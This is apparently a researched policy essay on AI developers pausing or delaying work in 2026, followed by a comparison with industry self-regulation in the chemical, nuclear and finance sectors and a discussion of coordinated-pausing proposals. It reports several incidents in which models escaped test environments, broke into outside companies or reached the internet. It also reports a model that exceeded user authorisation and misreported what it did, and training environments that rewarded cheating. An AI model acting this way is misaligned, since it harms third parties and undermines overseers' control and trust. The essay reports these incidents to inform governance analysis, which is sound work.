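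- Progress in AI could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely.

Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. If systems normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, at double that pace they would improve about 81-fold (9 × 9).

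The July revision also covers the case where AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down. If human researchers and new computers came to deliver only half the former pace and AI systems made up the other half, overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed by this route, even though it would depend heavily on AI for its research, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. That is a sensible aim for a warning sign, but it means Anthropic can rely on AI for much of its research before any promise to delay takes effect.

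None of the four revisions mentions that Anthropic applied the scenario in which it is in the lead, whether to Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced model from that spring, or to any other model. It may still have done so, because the policy does not require the company to announce that it considers itself ahead. thezvi thought on 1 April that Anthropic was arguably in the lead, but a lead in general ability would not have been enough. Anthropic would also have had to conclude that the model could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and that no competitor would soon have a similar one. It did pause some of its work that summer, months after dropping the pledge.

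## When developers held back on their own in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Even so, over the next ten months, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of their work eight times. These cases are the main evidence against the claim that a developer cannot hold back while its rivals carry on.

### Anthropic before July

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, only to selected partners. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI, meanwhile, kept releasing models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says it launched its first model with High cyber ability in February and has strengthened its safeguards with each launch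 since.

Anthropic described other delays from that spring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

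To see what such checks prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

### OpenAI and Anthropic after the July incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The models had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in, but the company paused only afterwards. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release while it tightened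 its controls and monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, though smaller ones continued. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

A second delay overlapped with this one. On 7 August OpenAI slowed development of Astra, the model it thought might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the July break-in. The company's own framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so OpenAI kept a voluntary commitment even though doing so delayed its model. California's law requiring developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks may also have contributed.

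OpenAI later confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts aimed at cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence on how Astra behaves without a malicious user is mixed. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

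Anthropic did not publicly join the August pause at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic maintained its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had made a similar pause. Its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and in response it had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for review.

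The first of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. A letter from Rep. Casar's office notes that Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's accident therefore led Anthropic to find its own. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

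Two other cases are harder to interpret. Meta delayed a Muse model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model broke into another company during a test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, but it is unclear whether this prompted the delay. Anthropic revealed in August that it had an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic has no plans to ship this model. Caution could be the reason, but companies also build models purely for research.

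### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitors flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This was its second pause in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. OpenAI expected to need more pauses, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

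The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also barred internet access, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. It did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had published further weaknesses they found in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

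Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did more than users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persisting with difficult tasks and staying within limits. The decision came at an awkward time, a day before the company's developer conference. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

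### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining from November to January and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Smaller research projects continued and made up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

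Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The aim is to stop a new model from immediately speeding up the development of its successor.

Rivals did not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google had disclosed an incident of its own, in which Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common ceiling on capabilities a week before Amodei's announcement.

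Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches argues that only Anthropic's own documents show both the original date and the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's IPO filing of 26 October had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore made a voluntary step more credible. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about its August pause until it had ended, so the pause could not help a rival decide whether to slow down in return.

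### How many came before an incident

| What the developer held back | How long | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | February to June | Skill at cyberattacks |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month from April | Flaws it found in its own checks |
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | July break-in |
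| OpenAI: Astra | 7 August to 3 September | Skill at cyberattacks |
| Anthropic: some tests and training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before its planned October release | Conduct in internal tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Wish for higher standards |

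Three of the eight cases were direct responses to an incident. Only the first two began before July, when the public learned that models had broken into real companies. The other three followed from internal tests or a general wish for more caution, by which time lawmakers and journalists were already watching closely. Developers therefore sometimes held back before anything had gone wrong, despite competition, but they did so more often after an incident.

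### What the delays cost

The delay to Mythos had the clearest cost, though the estimate is Amodei's own. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead at many points. But Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the third quarter, which included its August pauses, though it might have grown faster without them.

Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because a major index added the stock at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, and Anthropic had told investors about the delay a month earlier. The main downside, that Anthropic's next model will arrive later, will not show until 2027.

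Each company also had other new models to sell. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before its stock market debut, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that withholds one model while selling other new ones loses much less than one that stops altogether.

The delays were also short given how fast models were improving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company made no progress during a six-week delay, it would still progress about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had the year before (2 × 46/52).

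### Law, politics and customers

No regulator ordered any of these pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the Astra delay voluntarily. But both companies had reasons to fear what governments might do next. Members of Congress were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act in August, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Casar's office questioned Anthropic about its incidents. The break-ins also had identifiable victims who could complain or sue. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and California has sued over the Hugging Face incident.

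OpenAI probably withheld GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of its customers. Businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model even if no one else was at risk. When Anthropic delayed Mythos, the people at risk were mostly potential victims of cyberattacks who were not its customers. That delay also came before the summer's scandals, so it is the best example of restraint without much outside pressure.

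### How far restraint went

Defenders of voluntary action can point out that two competing companies gave up time, staff and a finished product when they saw a danger, and that one of them did so for four months while its rivals kept releasing models. The claim that no developer can hold back alone is false if it means that no developer can delay at all.

Advocates of binding rules can reply that the delays lasted weeks or a few months, and that developers may only have given up time they could spare. The longest delay came when Anthropic was arguably ahead, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a developer in the lead has room to be careful. In none of these cases did a developer stay stopped after a rival overtook it. Amodei called even six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

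The short pauses do not settle whether voluntary restraint can withstand competition, because they may have ended when the work was done rather than when competition became too strong. OpenAI could find and close the escape routes in 11 days. A harder test would be a safeguard that takes years, such as protecting model weights against states. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause when it expected to face that test.

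Anthropic's new waiting period is the most direct evidence that competition limits restraint. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, but Anthropic waits 14 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it, so some of the gap may reflect caution about an untried idea. But he considers the longer period right for the whole industry, and Anthropic has so far adopted about a fifth of it on its own.

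## What makes an agreement among competitors hold

Competing developers could in principle agree among themselves to the longer wait Amodei wants before a new model helps build the next one. If Alder and Birch each agreed to wait 60 days, their agreement would need five things to last.

The rule must be precise enough that both companies would recognise a breach, specifying, for example, whether an engineer may ask the new model to fix a bug in training code. Membership must cover every developer whose speed matters. If a third company, Cedar, is five weeks behind and has not signed, a 60-day wait could let it overtake both. Members must be able to see whether the others comply, although work inside a company leaves few traces outside it. A company must expect to lose more from a breach than it gains, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Finally, the agreement needs entry rules for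 companies that reach the frontier later, because newcomers that can stay out gain from everyone else's restraint, and founders that can set any terms they like can use safety rules to exclude rivals.

### A pledge that companies may refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a compromise between an unenforced promise and a rule that binds everyone. Companies may refuse to sign a safety pledge, but those that sign and then cheat face a penalty.

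A company has a reason to sign an agreement if the others will be careful only if it signs. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, suppose a signatory that cheats loses 2, and Birch goes fast unless Alder signs too. Alder earns 2 if it refuses, 2 if it signs and cheats (the 4 for going fast alone, minus 2), and 3 if it signs and keeps its word.

The race in the model lasts about 100 rounds and ends in a large prize. A careless company saves money and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two careless companies finish in two thirds of the time, so both are better off careless if the risk of disaster is below a third. Above that, both would do better being careful, but each is still tempted to be careless up to a risk of about 78%, because a company wins the whole prize instead of half if it is the only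 careless one. The table compares a penalty for every careless company with a penalty only for signatories who cheat.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the two companies together | No rule | Penalty for all | Penalty for cheating signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Too much care, if punishing is cheap and effective | Speed, because companies do not sign |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Speed | Care, but much carelessness if punishing is costly and the risk is in the lower part of the range | Mostly care, and usually more than with a penalty for all in the lower part of the range |
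| Above 78% | Care | Care | Care | Care |

The pledge therefore works better than having no rule when the danger is moderate. It works better than a rule for all companies when the danger is low, or when the danger is moderate and punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. If the penalty harmed violators too little relative to the harm to the punisher, some companies signed the pledge and then broke it.

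The advantage at low risk depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that took the risk, which fits frontier AI badly. "Best" therefore means best for the two racers. If an accident could also kill bystanders, a 30% risk would not be a reason to leave companies free to refuse. The model also assumes that a company can see a breach and punish it in the next round. It has only two players, and their pledge takes effect only if both sign. Among ten developers, one refusal could release the other nine, much as a single careless rival releases Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. Han and colleagues leave agreements among many companies to later research.

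### Chemical companies without a penalty

A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little enforcement there was. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but not by how much, and companies assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

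King and Lenox used the reports that American plants must file on their toxic emissions. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

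Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the cautious conclusion is that members did no better. King and Lenox blame opportunism, since a careless company could join for the reputation and change little.

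Comparing members with non-members misses any benefit that both groups share. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

Later research found worse results for pollution and better ones for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside. But in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

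The estimated reduction in accidents is fragile. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, so the estimate depends on a statistical correction for the kind of company that joined. The correction implies that members would have had 4.31 had they not joined, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The effect is significant only at the 10% level.

If both findings are right, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation matters for AI. Preventing accidents saves a company money on lawsuits and insurance, and mainly requires managers' attention. Cutting pollution requires new equipment and often brings no profit. An agreement without penalties may therefore help companies take measures that are already profitable, but not measures that a rival can profit by skipping.

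From 2005 the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants, reports no significant effect on accidents either. Outside certification does not seem to have been enough, possibly because a certifier can confirm that a company has the required management system without checking whether it pollutes less.

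### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, Rees credited INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety that followed. The utilities knew that an accident at one company would hurt them all, according to an account published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

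E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Experts review plants on site, and INPO continuously collects data on everything from single components to the number of incidents. A utility can compare its plants with the rest of the industry, and when INPO finds a serious gap, it notifies the utility in writing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

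The chief executives must then attend a meeting about the results of the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them, according to Claims Journal (2010). The criticism is severe but private. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about its coal plants. Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement rather than to federal authority or penalties.

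That view leaves out the role of the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Jack Devanney, a nuclear blogger who is scornful of the NRC, writes that the plants effectively insure each other under the federal law on nuclear accidents. He says a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Private criticism may have worked partly because executives knew what could follow if they ignored it.

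Nobody can separate these influences precisely. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules and enforcement after 1979, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs usually kept its customers, but a developer that withdraws a model may lose them within days.

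### Finance, where membership is compulsory

Brokerage firms compete with one another but cannot opt out of common rules. As Thomas (2026) describes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every American firm that trades securities for clients must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees. FINRA writes the rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them.

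The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA meets the conditions for a lasting agreement better than the chemical or nuclear bodies do, because the law requires firms to join and provides the sanction. It still failed to stop Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge fraud for years. Thomas says the SEC has repeatedly judged that the model's expertise and flexibility outweigh its weaknesses. However, the SEC is part of the system it was judging. Because membership is compulsory, there are again no non-members to compare with members, as King and Lenox did.

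### How much depends on the threat of law

A company may accept a strict industry code to avoid a stricter law. Suppose a law would cost Alder 16, and Alder thinks there is a 75% chance that legislators will pass it unless the industry acts. The expected cost is 12, so Alder gains from any code that prevents the law and costs less than 12. If the chance falls to 25%, the code must cost less than 4. An industry agreement is therefore likely to be weakest when politicians have lost interest in regulating.

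The history of industry codes fits this reasoning. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King looks back on his research and concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through either the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups. They also have impartial checks and a forum where members can change the rules.

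Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that government enforcement and the wish to deter boycotts influenced companies to join a voluntary federal programme to reduce toxic pollution. They also cite the economists Segerson and Miceli, who stress that such programmes can ease negotiations between companies and regulators. But the reasons companies join may not lead them to comply. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a sharp split in the research, with some economists finding that voluntary programmes reduce pollution considerably and others that they do nothing or make it worse.

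A legal duty can help even if it lets companies choose their own goals. In the 1990s, 14 states required plants that handled toxic chemicals to review their production and write their own plans for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on about 31,000 plants and found a measurable improvement where these laws applied. Responsible Care gave its members similar freedom without the force of law, and King and Lenox found no such benefit.

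### Whether AI developers could meet the conditions

There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, few enough that they could negotiate an agreement quickly and watch each other closely. But each company that stayed out would matter more than a small chemical firm did. A 60-day wait would use up almost half of the lead that Mozilla thinks the best American models have over open-weight ones.

The penalty for a breach would have to be very large. Suppose that breaking the waiting rule brought Anthropic an extra 5% of a year's revenue, or about $3.4 billion at its third-quarter rate. If inspectors caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $13 billion, assuming the company kept the extra revenue. Suspending a model would be easier to impose than such a fine. No penalty would be large enough after a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, so inspectors would have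 to find a breach before it did harm.

Breaches would also be hard to detect. An inspector who relied on company reports would not have known about the first break-in by Anthropic's models until Anthropic did. INPO shows that companies with a shared interest in safety can allow continuous access to operating data. AI developers have more to hide from one another than INPO's members do, because their training methods are trade secrets and each worries that the others might steal its weights. The inspectors would have to work for an independent body, and rivals would need to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

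AI developers are hurt less by one another's failures than nuclear utilities are. An AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island might lead to hostile laws for all developers, but a smaller scandal at one company can send its customers to another.

An agreement could apply to any company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would spare small firms and cover new rivals automatically. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so capable models would increasingly fall below a fixed limit.

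### An industry body with legal powers

Thomas wants Congress to create a self-regulatory body for AI modeled on FINRA. Companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would become the rule-making body under a new federal agency. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors.

If a model passed a danger threshold in biology, for example, its developer would have to submit further tests before release. The body could suspend a model released without these tests and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing. Thomas argues that such a body would keep up with AI better than Congress because it can update its rules in weeks or months, and that companies' staff know details that regulators don't. The legislation would also let rivals agree on standards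 without breaking competition law.

One objection is that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas replies that they already influence policy through lobbying the public cannot see, whereas this process would be formal and open to comment. He admits that a small membership concentrates power, and calls for independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene.

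These measures may not be enough. FINRA can bar a broker and still collect fees from thousands of others, but a body with twelve members that barred OpenAI or Google would lose a large part of its income and one of its board members. Its threat to bar them would be less believable, and the agency would probably have to make the hardest decisions itself.

Critics also fear that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. Thomas thinks this risk is less serious than in finance, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train and compliance would add little to that. This argument holds for rivals of OpenAI's size, but not for developers that spend less, if the membership rules also covered them.

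Thomas also discusses private governance, a design in which companies join a certified private body in return for protection from lawsuits. If one member's lapse leads the government to withdraw the body's certificate, every member loses its protection, so competitors would have a reason to police each other, as the utilities did. Thomas objects that bodies with few members would create little peer pressure, and that voluntary membership cannot stop a race.

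His own plan is only partly self-regulation. Congress would have to make it binding, though legislators would not have to write the technical rules. It also could not bind developers beyond the reach of American law.

### A mutual insurer

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer, charge more for risky conduct or refuse cover. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

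Trout favours a legal requirement that a few major developers carry insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. If five developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion claim against Birch would cost Alder $2 billion, so Alder would want the insurer to inspect Birch thoroughly. A single insurer would also have no reason to underprice risk to win customers from competitors, a practice that has undermined insurers' discipline in other markets.

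The market is unlikely to produce such an insurer on its own, so this proposal also begins with a mandate. The proposal would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' conduct, which the chemical code did not. Trout expects insurers to be especially useful against catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent those and companies tend to underestimate them.

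Catastrophes are also the hardest risks to price and pay for. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides a further layer above that. In cybersecurity, where data is secret and soon out of date, insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risk. They eventually did so mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. A mutual insurer for AI could likewise require precautions against known failures, such as models escaping from badly isolated tests, but it would have much less evidence for judging whether a new model could help someone start a pandemic.

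## The agreements AI developers made in 2026 and the limits set by competition law

The developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has none of the powers that Thomas wants Congress to give it. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper by the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share information voluntarily. Few details of the agreement are public. Felstead thinks the Forum is useful for agreeing on broad principles, addressing policymakers together and exchanging some information, but he looks to direct agreements between companies for binding commitments. The arrangements he describes don't require members to test models, tell each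 other about accidents or delay releases.

Two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in 2025 and ran a joint safety evaluation, but only of models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared that working together on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

### A plan for pausing together

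In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Under the scheme, frontier models are tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have investigated the capability, contained it and met the scheme's safety thresholds.

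The scheme has several versions, which differ in who decides whether to pause. In the loosest, each company decides for itself, under public pressure. In a stricter one, the companies sign a formal agreement. In another, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

Coordinated pausing could ease the pressure Karnofsky felt to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. If Alder's failure also stops Birch, Alder loses time but does not fall behind Birch. Birch, however, is delayed by a danger in another developer's model, so it has a strong reason to argue that its own model is not similar, and somebody has to settle that dispute. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2026, when it wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

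### From an employees' letter to Amodei's three steps

Anthropic made that remark in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For this to work, several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Felstead contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures. No developer paused, he thinks because none could be confident that the others would follow.

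In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their statement is evidence from insiders that the pressure exists, though they had some reason to stress it because they were asking for government help.

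Amodei published a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, does not call for an end to training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

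1. Each frontier developer gives a resident team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
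3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, which Amodei called key to verifying any promise to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted regulation but argued that laws take time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

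Amodei's rivals replied the same day. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also agreed publicly. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that this did not endorse any specific policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Much of the race would continue even then, because developers can use unreleased models to build the next ones.

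### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out at least part of its promise within five weeks. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

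METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

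Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks over the terms. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access and redactions.

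Altman's promise is harder to check. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems that autumn, but a review is a smaller step than a permanent team. After Amodei's November essay, thezvi wrote that the commitment to employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to keep secret.

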